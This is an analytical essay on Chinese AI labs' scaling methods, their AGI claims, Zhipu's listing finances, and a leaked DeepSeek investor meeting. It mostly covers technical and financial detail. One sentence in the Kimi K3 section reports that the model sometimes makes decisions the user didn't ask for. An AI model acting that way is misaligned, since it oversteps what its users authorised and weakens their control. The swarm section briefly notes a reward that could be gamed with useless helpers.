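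He proposed that the field measure "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of investment. But intelligence has no agreed unit, so a laboratory could pick whichever benchmark makes its ratio look best. In the fuller transcript, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he calls brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the upper limit of intelligence, though he does not deny that it works.

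Tang was very confident that a new paradigm would arrive in 2026. He hoped that Zhipu would find it but said it might not.

Comparing Chinese models with American ones, Tang also warned that "our gap might still be widening". The success of China's open models had led some people to think that they had overtaken America's, but most American models are closed. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) attributes a similar warning to the speakers in general.

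The chief scientist of a newly listed company would not normally want to warn about falling behind. Tang may have meant the warning partly as a request for help. He went on to say that the government could improve conditions for researchers, and Li Guangmi closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power. But the warning did nothing to sell Zhipu's models or shares, which makes it more believable than most of what the company says about itself.

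### Lin Junyang's 20%

Lin, who then led the Qwen team, estimated that America had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their computing power into next-generation research, whereas "for us" delivery work already took up the vast majority. "Us" might mean Chinese laboratories in general, but Tang took it as a remark about Lin's job and said Lin should have more time for research.

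Alibaba had presented its infrastructure spending as part of the path to superintelligence. If most of the chips serve customers, that spending is poor evidence of how hard the company is trying to build it.

Li Guangmi asked the panel about China's chances of taking the lead. Lin called this a dangerous question and at first gave no figure. Li then asked for the probability "that the leading AI company will be a Chinese one" in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and called that very optimistic. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the chance was quite high.

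The question was about rank, so Lin could have given the same answer whether he expected AGI within five years or never. But his 20% estimate covered every Chinese firm, so his odds for Alibaba must have been lower.

He was more hopeful than Tang about scaling itself. He thought that reinforcement learning was at an early stage and that nobody had yet put enough computing power into it. When a model company runs into a problem, he said, it can retrain the model or use more chips. He also thought developers could build agents that work alone for long periods if they kept improving the models, for example through scaling.

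But Lin didn't think that was all AI needed. He expected the next paradigm to be self-learning, and he pointed out that computers alone can't develop a drug, because a person or robot has to run the experiments. His idea of AGI was also much more modest than Eddie Wu's "super scientists". To him, it was about the rare problems for which a person can't find help anywhere.

Lin said that rich laboratories can waste chips as they innovate, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and computing systems together. Moonshot has described this joint design in the most detail.

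### Yang Zhilin's three aims

Yang's talk at AGI-Next was mostly formulas. He set out the whole programme on 18 March 2026 in "How We Scaled Kimi K2.5", a talk at Nvidia's GTC conference. *Why Kimi Built a World-Class LLM* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives the fullest account of it, and was written with the help of AI and checked against Moonshot's papers. Yang had three aims: to learn more from each token, to handle longer contexts, and to make many agents work together. He expected the three gains to multiply together. *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲* (Li, 2026) reports that he also said many of the field's technical standards were eight or nine years old and becoming a bottleneck for scaling.

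#### Muon and QK-Clip

The first of these standards was the optimizer, Adam. Moonshot replaced it with Muon, which the researcher Keller Jordan had published in 2024.

A layer's parameters form a matrix, and after each batch the training software works out how to change it. A few directions usually dominate the change. Muon evens out the change across directions, so the model also learns from the weaker signals. If the raw update would move the matrix by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, Muon moves it by about the same amount in both.

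In February 2025 Moonshot's researchers reported that the optimizer Muon worked on large models with two changes, though many people had expected it to fail. They added weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero, and matched the size of Muon's updates to Adam's. Muon then reached the same performance as Adam with about half the computing power.

Training became unstable when they went further. In attention, the model gives each token a query and a key, and multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. Scores normally stay below 100, but with Muon some passed 1,000. Softmax is exponential, so a lead of only 20 gives one token almost 500 million times the weight of another. With scores in the thousands, the model attends almost entirely to one token, and the loss can shoot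 up.

Moonshot's remedy was QK-Clip. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention), the software finds the largest score, S_max, and compares it with a threshold, τ:

γ = min(1, τ/S_max)

If S_max is 400 and τ is 100, γ is 0.25. The score is a product of a query and a key, so multiplying the parameters behind each by √0.25, or 0.5, reduces the score to 100. The software doesn't change heads below the threshold.

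Yang showed that the loss followed the same curve with and without clipping. The largest scores rose to 100, stayed there for a while and then came down by themselves. In the K2 technical report, the Kimi Team states that the whole pre-training run had no loss spikes.

#### What a doubling is worth

Yang insisted that token efficiency does more than save money. He repeated his argument that learning twice as much from each token is like having twice as much text, this time using the example of a world with only 5 trillion good tokens. The Kimi Team makes the same argument in the introduction to its K2 report, calling token efficiency "a critical scaling coefficient" because good data is limited.

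The scaling law from the first section shows how much this is worth. If training behaves as though D had doubled, the data term becomes

B/(2D)^b = 2^(−b) × B/D^b

DeepMind's original 2022 fit had b = 0.28. Since 2^(−0.28) is about 0.82, the data term falls by about 18%. For Yang's example of 5 trillion tokens, the 2022 constants and the corrected ones give these results:

| | 2022 constants (b = 0.28) | Corrected constants (b = 0.3658) |
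|---|---|---|
| Data term with 5 trillion tokens | 0.114 | 0.047 |
| Data term after the doubling | 0.094 | 0.037 |
| Fall in the data term | 18% | 22% |
| Fall in the predicted loss | 0.020 | 0.011 |

The percentages are respectable, but they apply to a small part of the loss. The doubling doesn't change E or the size term, and a second doubling will need another invention as good as Muon.

Moonshot measured a saving in computing power, while Yang's argument was about a shortage of text. The distinction matters little for a model trained at the Chinchilla ratio. With the corrected constants, halving the computing power needed helps about as much as having 2.1 times the text.

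#### A memory of fixed size

Yang's second aim was longer context. In 2024 he had relied on the history of the field to support this aim, but he now had better evidence. He compared a transformer with an LSTM that had the same number of parameters and training tokens. The transformer's next-token predictions kept improving further into a text, while the LSTM's stopped improving after a certain length.

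That is good evidence that context itself matters, but it doesn't show that the benefit continues to a billion tokens, the figure Yang named in 2024. Lin told the AGI-Next panel that longer context often makes models dumber.

Ordinary attention not only compares every token with every earlier one but also has to store a key and a value for each. Moonshot's Kimi Linear design replaces it in three layers out of four with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which has a memory of fixed size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by another team that adopted KDA, describes how it works. For each new token, the memory S changes in two steps:

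S′ = Diag(α) × S

S_new = S′ + β × k × (v − v′)ᵀ

In the first step the memory fades. α is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of S, so some rows can keep information for a long time while others clear quickly. In the second step the model writes to the memory. k is the new token's key, v is the value to store, v′ is what the memory already returns for that key, and β sets how strongly to write.

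Suppose a computer program sets x to 3 and later sets it to 5. The memory returns 3 for x, so the model writes only the difference, 2, and the memory then returns 5. A memory that added new values to old ones would return 8.

A memory of fixed size can't hold a whole book exactly, so every fourth layer keeps full attention. Hamamoto reports that the design cut the storage for keys and values by up to 75%, as expected when three layers in four no longer store them. It produced text up to 6.3 times faster with a context of a million tokens. It scored 84.3 on RULER, a test of long-context ability, compared with 81.3 for full attention.

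Moonshot made these measurements itself, but the AliceAI team ran a separate comparison. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, it replaced Gated DeltaNet, the method in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, with KDA. The loss fell by about 0.02, and mathematics results improved by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The team was choosing a design for its own model, so it had no reason to favor Moonshot. Its test confirms that KDA is the better of the two efficient methods, but doesn't confirm Moonshot's bolder claim that KDA beats full attention.

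KDA also leaves full attention in one layer out of four, so there are a quarter as many comparisons, but their number still grows with the square of the length. Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens, a thousandth of Yang's billion.

#### Swarms

Yang's third aim was the agent swarm, in which one model divides a task among up to 100 others that work at the same time, then combines their results. Moonshot trained K2.5 to do this with three rewards. The first is for creating helpers, because the model otherwise reverts to doing everything itself. The second is for subtasks the helpers complete, because the first reward alone would encourage the model to create helpers with nothing useful to do. The third is for the final result. The first two shrink towards zero as training goes on.

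On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent scored 60.6%. The swarm was also up to 4.5 times faster. But a hundred agents can use far more computing power than one, so the result doesn't show that a swarm is more efficient. It shows that a swarm can quickly turn extra computing power into better answers. This is scaling in the wide sense, although N and D don't change.

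K2.5 also provided evidence on the dispute between StepFun and DeepSeek over multimodality. Moonshot trained it on text and images together from the beginning. After reinforcement learning on purely visual tasks, its score on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%. Lin had been satisfied when vision did not make his model worse. A gain of 1.7 points on one test is small, and a comparison with a model given the same amount of extra training on text alone would make it more convincing. Still, the result favours StepFun's view and comes from one of its competitors.

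### From the papers to Kimi K3

At GTC Yang also introduced a method called Attention Residuals. A layer in a transformer normally receives the sum of all the earlier layers' outputs. Attention Residuals lets it give more weight to the more useful outputs. In Moonshot's tests, a model with this change reached the same loss as an ordinary one trained with 1.25 times the computing power.

Yang said his team decides whether to trust such a result by training models of several sizes, a "scaling ladder", and checking the gain at each size. He said researchers ten years ago lacked this rigour and published ideas that nobody could firmly confirm.

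In July Moonshot used these methods in a very large model, K3. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that K3 keeps Kimi Linear's arrangement of attention layers but has 58 times as many total parameters. Moonshot therefore built its most expensive model on designs it had tested on much smaller ones. This is stronger evidence than a keynote would be that Moonshot expects patterns measured in small models to hold in large ones.

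The engineers had to compromise. According to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), letting each of K3's 93 layers read every earlier layer separately would have moved too much data between chips, so they grouped the layers into blocks of 12, which left nine sources to read from. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 896 experts, but K3 routes each token to only 16 of them and compresses the data by half before sending it.

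The same article gives the model 104.2 billion active parameters. At that size, Yang's 2024 target would have required about 160 trillion tokens instead of 190 trillion, which is still an unlikely amount.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that its changes made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2. If Attention Residuals accounts for a factor of 1.25, the other changes must account for a factor of 2. K2 already used Muon, so the total gain over a model trained with Adam might be fivefold, if the gains multiply. Even that would be only half the smallest American advantage in computing power that Lin thought likely. American laboratories can also use Moonshot's methods, because the company publishes them.

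Moonshot says K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall and gives users a noticeably worse experience. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools, compared with 53.3 for Claude Fable 5. Moonshot also says K3 can become unstable if the surrounding software fails to pass back its earlier reasoning, and that it sometimes makes decisions the user didn't ask for.

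The announcement presents size as an achievement, noting that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months, but it never mentions AGI. The K2 report uses the term "agentic intelligence", and the abstract of the K2.5 report uses "general agentic intelligence". If Moonshot talked about AGI mainly to attract researchers, its technical publications would be an obvious place to do it.

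Yang talks about AGI only in his speeches. At AGI-Next, he quoted Kimi's answer to the question of why people should keep developing AGI, which was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilization. Moonshot trained Kimi, so its answer isn't independent support for his view.

A week after GTC, Yang Zhilin spoke to a broader audience at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案* (Li, 2026) reports that he described building large models as turning more energy into intelligence. He called scaling the foundation of all past progress in AI but said it was a contest in efficiency, not brute force. He then went through the same three aims. The article presents them as a Chinese alternative to old industry standards, as one would expect at such an event, but his technical argument was the same as at GTC.

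### What the other four laboratories report

DeepSeek's technical reports say more about AGI than Moonshot's do. The DeepSeek-V3 report, from late December 2024, names AGI as the ultimate goal and says the company plans to try to get past the limits of the transformer.

The R1 report followed in January 2025. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to raise its base model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The researchers also found that they could improve small models cheaply by training them on R1's answers, but they added that going beyond the present limits of intelligence might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

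DeepSeek is the company best known for using little computing power. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, it said that it had used more than 10% as much computing power on post-training as on pre-training. The company admitted that V3.2 knew less about the world than the best closed models because it had been trained with less computing power, and planned to fix this with more pre-training.

DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models for V4 and then had a single model learn from all of them, according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report*. Moonshot did the same with nine specialists for K3. Both firms were trying to stop gains in one subject from causing losses in another, a problem that a larger model doesn't automatically solve.

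The Qwen3 report of May 2025 opens by describing AGI and ASI as long-standing goals of humanity. The team had trained on 36 trillion tokens and planned more pre-training, much longer contexts and more reinforcement learning for agents. At AGI-Next, Lin said Qwen's context had passed a million tokens and had reached several million internally, but that this might still not be enough.

Zhipu's flagship model grew from 355 billion parameters in GLM-4.5 (July 2025) to 744 billion in GLM-5 (February 2026). When it released GLM-5, the company said that scaling was still one of the most important ways to improve the "intelligence efficiency" of AGI. A month earlier, Tang had used "intelligence efficiency" to mean getting the same gains with less scaling, so either the company adopted his term without accepting his argument, or the term is too vague to be useful.

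At AGI-Next, Tang described how Zhipu scaled up reinforcement learning. Soon after the release of GLM-4.5, users asked it to write a complete version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt, and the result was full of bugs. Zhipu needed more tasks whose results a computer could check, so it collected a large number of programming environments that provided them and trained on those.

StepFun has studied scaling in unusual depth. For a March 2025 paper, its researchers and their colleagues trained about 3,700 models, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, to find out how the best learning rate and batch size change with model size and the amount of training data. The learning rate is how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size is how much text the model reads between updates. A good formula for them saves a developer from guessing on a large run. The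 company's July 2025 report on Step-3, a model with 321 billion parameters, is mainly about making output cheaper. StepFun designed the model's attention and its computing system together to lower the cost of each token.

The formula C = 6 × N × D, applied to active parameters, gives a rough idea of what these firms were scaling.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training operations |
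|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3, largest open model | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |

Kimi K2, at about 3.0 × 10^24, falls in the same narrow range. Between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Zhipu doubled the total number of parameters but raised the computing power for pre-training by only about 55%. From the end of 2024 to early 2026, these laboratories added parameters, text and reinforcement learning much more readily than computing power for pre-training. Lin's remarks and DeepSeek's admission suggest that they lacked the chips, though they may have preferred it that way.

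### Which claim the work supports

All five teams' results support the claim that scaling still brings gains. Moonshot and StepFun have done the most to measure how those gains depend on size, and Moonshot has gone furthest in relying on such measurements to build a large model. DeepSeek provides the best evidence for a second claim, that scaling is necessary, because it traced a particular weakness to a shortage of training compute. But that finding covers only its current kind of model, and a different kind might not need more compute. Qwen's plans are consistent with both claims. Zhipu's larger models are consistent with the first, though its chief scientist openly argues against relying on scaling.

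These firms put most of their effort into making scaling cheaper. A team would be unlikely to test 3,700 models to learn how to scale a method that it thought had reached its limit. But the motive may be commercial, because a company that sells tokens profits from cheaper ones even if its models never improve again. That motive explains Step-3 well, and part of the case for KDA. It explains Muon and StepFun's formula less well, because they are useful only to a firm that intends to keep training large models.

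None of this work shows that scaling is enough to reach human-level ability. A method that reaches the same loss with half the compute takes a laboratory further along the same curve, which may or may not lead there. The researchers don't seem to think the present recipe is complete. DeepSeek wants to get past the transformer's limits, Tang is looking for memory and continual learning, and Lin expects the next advance to come from self-learning. Yang saw no major problem with the transformer in 2024, but has since replaced most of its attention layers and the way it passes information from one layer to the next.

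## What Zhipu told the stock exchange

Zhipu published its prospectus on 30 December 2025, nine days before it listed in Hong Kong. A prospectus is a different kind of evidence from a talk, because directors who mislead the buyers of new shares risk lawsuits or prosecution, while a researcher who exaggerates in front of other specialists risks embarrassment. Moonshot and StepFun were still planning their share sales late in 2026, so Zhipu is the start-up whose mission is easiest to compare with its accounts.

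In an announcement on 19 December 2025, Knowledge Atlas Technology (Zhipu's registered name at the time) told prospective investors to base their decisions solely on the registered prospectus. This formally excluded anything its scientists had said at conferences.

The figures in Zhipu's prospectus deserve more trust than its stated mission. The threat of liability is a weaker check on an aim, which is much harder to prove false than a revenue figure that accountants check. Zhipu says it was founded "on the bold idea of pursuing innovation toward artificial general intelligence", and a court would struggle to show that its founders never had the idea. Zhipu was also using the prospectus to sell 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each. The figures can show whether Zhipu spends money as a company with that mission would.

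### AGI in the legal text

In the glossary of its annual results, Knowledge Atlas Technology defines AGI as AI that "matches and even surpasses human capabilities across all cognitive tasks". Because of the word "all", a model that did most office work as well as people but failed at one kind of reasoning wouldn't count. Chief executive Zhang Peng's standard, the performance of an average person, is easier to meet. The definition doesn't require the emotions or consciousness at the top of Zhipu's five-level plan.

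The prospectus also describes a more practical route to AGI than the five levels. Zhipu says machines need three human faculties to think like people, and it has products for each. Its reasoning models provide deep thinking, its image, video and voice models provide cognition, and its AutoGLM agents provide tool use. These categories are a sensible way to organize products, but they are inadequate as a theory of AGI because they leave out memory and continual learning, which Tang Jie named as weaknesses of current models less than two weeks later.

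In its annual results, Zhipu says that its advantage over competitors "lies not in the accumulation of computing power" but in its understanding of intelligence. It doesn't tell shareholders that scale will be enough. This position is convenient for a company with limited access to the best chips. The statement is also about competition, so a firm could make it and still believe that scaling leads to AGI, knowing that richer rivals will always have more computing power.

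The same document contains a formula:

AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

Zhipu says that the upper bound of intelligence, meaning how capable its best model is, determines what it can charge, and that token consumption determines how much it sells. The formula is therefore close to the ordinary definition of revenue, price times quantity, and would apply equally well to a language model company with no interest in AGI.

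Zhipu chose to refer to AGI, though it didn't need to do so to qualify for a listing. It listed under a chapter of the exchange's rules for specialist technology companies because it couldn't meet the ordinary financial tests. To use that chapter, it had to show that its products belonged to an accepted sector, in this case artificial intelligence. Its examples included models that review documents for internet companies and a system that monitors bus traffic and estimates arrival times.

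Zhipu is more cautious about AGI in its risk factors than in its mission. It warns of "substantial uncertainties in the future realization of AGI" and describes its development as still at an early stage. Eddie Wu of Alibaba had called AGI a certainty three months earlier, in a speech that carried much less legal risk. The warning is only weak evidence of what Zhipu's leaders believe, because a sincere founder could accept it and a cynical one would want protection from shareholder complaints if AGI never arrived.

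Other risks affect the research more directly. Zhipu says it must keep investing heavily, that the investment may not produce innovations, and that it has a short record of selling its products. It relies on other companies for computing power, and an interruption or a price rise could hurt it. In January 2025 the American government put Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which restricts what American technology they can buy without a licence.

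### Revenue, losses and research

The prospectus covers 2022 to the first half of 2025, and the annual results complete that year. Amounts are in millions of yuan.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 | 190.9 | 724.3 |
| Loss | 143.7 | 788.0 | 2,958.0 | 2,357.9 | 4,718.2 |
| Research and development | 84.4 | 528.9 | 2,195.4 | 1,594.7 | 3,180.4 |
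| Research per yuan of revenue | 1.47 | 4.25 | 7.03 | 8.35 | 4.39 |
| Revenue from systems installed for clients | 95.5% | 90.4% | 84.5% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| Revenue from cloud services | 4.5% | 9.6% | 15.5% | 15.2% | 26.3% |

Zhipu's research spending grew 26-fold between 2022 and 2024, while its revenue grew a little more than fivefold. In the first half of 2025 it spent more than eight yuan on research for every yuan of revenue.

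That last ratio is misleading because Zhipu earns most of its revenue late in the year. It records revenue from an installed system only when the client accepts the system, and about 86% of its 2024 revenue came in the second half. Subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year figures allows a fairer comparison.

| | Revenue | Research and development | Research per yuan of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
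| First half of 2024 | 44.9 | 859.2 | 19.13 |
| Second half of 2024 | 267.5 | 1,336.2 | 5.00 |
| First half of 2025 | 190.9 | 1,594.7 | 8.35 |
| Second half of 2025 | 533.5 | 1,585.8 | 2.97 |

Zhipu's ratio of research spending to revenue was lower in each half of 2025 than in the same half of 2024. Revenue was catching up with research spending before the company listed, but was still far below it.

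The headline losses also need adjustment. Early investors had the right to make Zhipu buy back their shares, so accountants treated those shares as a debt, and growth in the debt added 937 million yuan to the 2025 loss. The debt became ordinary share capital when Zhipu listed. Share-based pay added another 558 million yuan. Without these items and the cost of listing, Zhipu lost 3,182 million yuan, almost exactly what it spent on research. The match is partly a coincidence, since the research figure includes some of the share-based pay, but it shows that a company with the same sales and no research budget would have lost comparatively little.

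#### How much went on computing power

Knowledge Atlas Technology attributes the rise in research spending in 2025 to a larger research team, more share-based pay and higher fees to computing suppliers. Its total pay bill gives a minimum for the part that didn't go on staff. The company paid everyone it employed, including sales staff and managers, 1,363 million yuan. Even if all of them had been researchers, the remainder would be

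3,180 − 1,363 = 1,817 million yuan

or 57% of research spending. The true figure must be higher, because many employees did other work. Not all of the remainder was computing power, since Zhipu also pays outside firms to clean data and evaluate models, but computing power was probably most of it.

Zhipu spent much less on serving customers than on research. In the first half of 2025, its cost of sales included only about 36 million yuan for computing services. That amount rose later in the year, but even the total cost of sales for 2025, including staff, was 428 million yuan. Research costs, excluding pay, were at least four times that total.

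This seems to contradict Lin Junyang's remark at AGI-Next that delivery took up most of the computing power. But Zhipu differs from Alibaba in that many of its clients run its models on their own hardware, which doesn't appear in Zhipu's costs. The comparison covers only what Zhipu itself paid for, which was mostly research.

At the end of 2025, Zhipu owed its computing suppliers 727 million yuan, slightly more than its revenue for the year. A year earlier, it had owed them 269 million.

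Zhipu's capital expenditure fell by 84% in 2025, from 462 million yuan to 75 million. The company explains that it mainly leased computing equipment in 2024, which counts as capital expenditure, but mainly bought computing as a service in 2025, which doesn't. The fall therefore isn't evidence that Zhipu was training less.

### Seventy per cent of the proceeds

Zhipu expected to receive HK$4,173 million from the listing after costs, not counting any extra shares sold under an option. It assigned 70% of this, or HK$2,921 million, to research on "general-purpose large AI models". It assigned 10% each to its platform for selling models, to partnerships and investments, and to general expenses.

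The summary of the plan lists general-purpose large models as a use for the money but does not list AGI. Zhipu already sells such models, so it could spend all the money as promised on developing the next version of a product.

Research already made up 80% of Zhipu's spending on research, marketing and administration in the first half of 2025, so the plan to spend 70% of the new money on research did not commit the company to a change of direction.

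At the exchange rate implied by the prospectus, HK$2,921 million is about 2,650 million yuan, enough for ten months of research at the 2025 rate. But Zhipu also had 8,943 million yuan in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of October 2025. It had used 327 million yuan a month in the first half of the year, and on that basis it estimated that it could continue for 27 months without the listing and almost 39 months with it.

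That estimate assumes that Zhipu wouldn't hire many more researchers or make large investments. It is a calculation for investors rather than a research plan, but the assumption is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. If monthly costs doubled, the 39 months would fall to about 19.

### Tang Jie's letter

Zhipu had asked investors in its prospectus to fund work on general-purpose models. But in a letter on 8 January 2026, the day the company's shares began trading, Tang Jie announced X-Lab, which was meant to look for methods beyond those behind such models. Tang made the same case for new methods to researchers two days later.

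He also remarked on Liang Wenfeng's commitment to AGI. Researchers, who might consider working for either company, were a more natural audience for this than new shareholders. He would have had little reason to mention a rival's resolve if the letter was meant only to please them.

The letter is better evidence of Tang's own view than of the company's priorities. Announcing a research unit is easy, and the description of X-Lab would fit a team of ten people as well as a unit with a fifth of Zhipu's computing power. A budget or headcount would be much better evidence of the unit's priority. Zhipu discusses software engineering, long tasks, operating systems and the export of tokens in the outlook section of its annual results, but doesn't mention X-Lab.

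### Spending around the listing

The annual results that Zhipu published in 2026 cover a year that ended before the company received the money from its listing. They can therefore show what it did while preparing to list, but not how it used the money.

Research spending rose by 45% for the year, but about three-quarters of the increase came in the first half. Spending in the second half was 0.6% lower than in the first, although revenue almost tripled. Share-based pay rose from 159 million yuan in the first half to 399 million in the second, and some of that went to researchers, so cash spending on research may have fallen noticeably.

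This could have a harmless explanation. Zhipu may have been saving money until the listing was certain, or paid less for computing. Six months is also a short period for a company whose costs depend on when it trains a large model. Still, a firm that put research before everything else would probably have spent some of the extra revenue on more research.

Zhipu had planned to direct more resources towards cloud services, and its results show it was doing so. Cloud revenue almost quadrupled to 190 million yuan, and the share of that revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service (the gross margin) rose from 3.3% to 18.9%. Zhipu's coding subscription had attracted over 242,000 paying developers, and in February 2026 the company raised its price by 30%. It says customers wanted more computing power than it could supply.

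Because of the shortage, Zhipu has to choose between using chips to serve developers, which brings in money now, and using them to test new architectures, which may never do so. In its results, Zhipu promises to invest more in response, particularly in making its models run well on Chinese chips. This work would help research as well as customers, but Zhipu presents it as a way to support growing token consumption.

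On 1 June 2026 the board proposed to sell more shares, this time in Shanghai. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *建議A股發行並在科創板上市及其他附加決議案* (2026) gives a range of 9.1 million to 38.8 million new shares, or 2% to 8% of all shares after the sale. It also includes a proposal to change the company's English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. The sale needed approval from shareholders, China's securities regulator and the Shanghai exchange.

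The range implies that Zhipu had about 445.8 million shares in June, the same number as after the Hong Kong listing. At its market value of around HK$185 billion in early December, each share was worth about HK$415, so the sale would raise between HK$3.8 billion and HK$16 billion. That would pay for one to four and a half years of research at the 2025 rate. These figures are only rough, because Shanghai investors might pay a different price and the shares had already fallen steeply since June.

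### A label for enterprise software

One reading of these documents is that Zhipu is an enterprise software company that talks about AGI to get a higher valuation. Almost three-quarters of its 2025 revenue came from systems it installed for clients. The broker KGI (2026) introduced Zhipu to investors in July as a technology-driven developer of large models "focused on the enterprise". But Zhipu says in its annual results that it is "not a traditional software company" and that faith in AGI drives it.

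The valuation gives this reading some support. At the offer price Zhipu was worth HK$51.2 billion, almost 150 times its 2024 revenue. Cyberport, the government-owned Hong Kong technology park where Zhipu is a tenant, also used the label. Its press release celebrating the listing, *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026), described Zhipu as the first listed company whose core business was foundation models for AGI.

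But investors didn't need to believe in AGI to pay the offer price. Frost & Sullivan, the consultancy Zhipu hired for the prospectus, expected Chinese institutions to spend 90.4 billion yuan a year on large models by 2030, compared with 4.7 billion in 2024. If Zhipu kept its 6.6% share, its revenue would be

0.066 × 90.4 ≈ 6.0 billion yuan

The offer price valued the company at less than eight times that amount, so an investor who trusted the forecast could have bought the shares as a bet on ordinary business software. The forecast is generous, since it assumes 19-fold growth in six years and comes from a firm that Zhipu was paying. Even so, the prospect of AGI can't be the only explanation for the price.

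The research spending is a bigger problem for the reading that AGI was only a label for Zhipu. Between 2022 and 2025 the company spent almost 6 billion yuan on research and earned 1.2 billion in revenue. If it had wanted only the label, it could have adapted one of the strong models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others give away for its clients. That would have been a poorer business, because some clients want a supplier with its own technology and investors might have paid less for the company, but it would have cost a fraction as much.

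The spending doesn't prove that Zhipu is pursuing AGI, either. Any company that wanted to sell the best coding model in China would also have to train large models and pay for computing power. Zhipu itself attributes the growth in its cloud revenue to more capable models. From the accounts alone, research towards AGI looks the same as product development.

### A business that pays for research

Zhipu's accounts don't support the more sympathetic reading that installing software for banks and city governments pays for the research it cares about. Gross profit in 2025 was 297 million yuan, about 9% of research spending, and marketing alone cost 391 million, so nothing was left for research. Gross profit last exceeded marketing costs in 2022, by only 16 million yuan.

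Investors funded Zhipu's research, putting more than 8.36 billion yuan into the company over eight rounds before the listing. That was over 2 billion yuan more than Zhipu spent on research from 2022 to 2025. The Shanghai proposal suggests that the company expected to keep depending on investors.

Zhipu's customers may have helped it raise money for research, even though their payments didn't cover the expense. Investors are more willing to fund research when a company has more than 8,000 institutional clients and revenue that doubles every year, because both suggest that better models will bring in money.

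It is hard to tell how much of Zhipu's budget reflects a belief in AGI. Its researchers may want AGI and its shareholders may want a profitable software company, but for now both can support the same budget because a better model serves both aims. The installed systems also compete with research for staff, since Zhipu says it had to put more resources into delivering them in 2025. Their gross margin fell from 66.0% to 48.8%.

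The two aims would conflict if customers stopped paying more for better models, or if X-Lab needed chips that could otherwise serve paying developers. A company that was using AGI as a label would then cut its long-term research first. Zhipu's accounts don't show what it would do, because in the years they cover it could raise enough money to pursue both aims.

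## The leaked record of DeepSeek's investor meeting

In May 2026, Liang Wenfeng spent about four hours online with investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. His remarks were much looser than the language of any prospectus, and the host asked everyone not to record the screen or pass on figures. In July, a text of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet anyway. If it is genuine, it is the closest thing to a private statement by the head of any of the five firms.

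### Where the text came from

The fullest version of the record is on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial website, with a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. The Low Down, a newsletter by the firm Momentum Works, published some of the questions and answers in English and warned that its translation might contain errors or omissions. The newsletter calls its source a PDF in one place and a recording in another, so it's unclear whether anyone outside the meeting has heard any audio. Sinocism (2026) carries a translation of another compilation that the Chinese outlet Guiji Guancha Pro published on 23 July.

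State-owned Yicai also reported the remarks, citing a transcript, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. But none of these outlets names a participant who vouches for the text, and they may all have worked from the same document.

Reports from before the leak are better evidence. In June, Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* reported, citing a source, that Liang had told an online meeting in May that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else. The July text has him saying much the same at greater length. In it, for example, he turns down video generation because it does nothing for intelligence, although he calls it a good business.

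TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) and The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* had also described Liang's message to investors while the round was still open. The Next Web relied on Bloomberg, and TMTPost may have too. A forger could have started from these reports, but would have had to invent four hours of technical and financial detail. The dates Liang gives also fit. He mentions a model release at the end of April and expects the next at the end of June.

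The text is also full of mistakes that speech-recognition software would make. An investor asks about bringing a coding agent up to the level of "Office" and catching up with "MILES" or "MIS". The investor probably said Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models, and another investor mentions an "O4.7", which would be Opus 4.7. The Low Down explains "MILES" and "MIS" as DeepSeek's own training software, but DeepSeek wouldn't need to catch up with its own software. Such errors make it less likely that the script was invented, but they also make it unwise to rely heavily on any single sentence.

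### The pause in fundraising

DeepSeek was about to sign a second round of investors when the text appeared. On 25 July, Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported for Bloomberg that the company had verbally told some of these investors to wait. People familiar with the matter said this was partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, identifies the comments as those about dependence on Nvidia and China's lag behind America, but she relays Bloomberg's story and doesn't independently confirm it.

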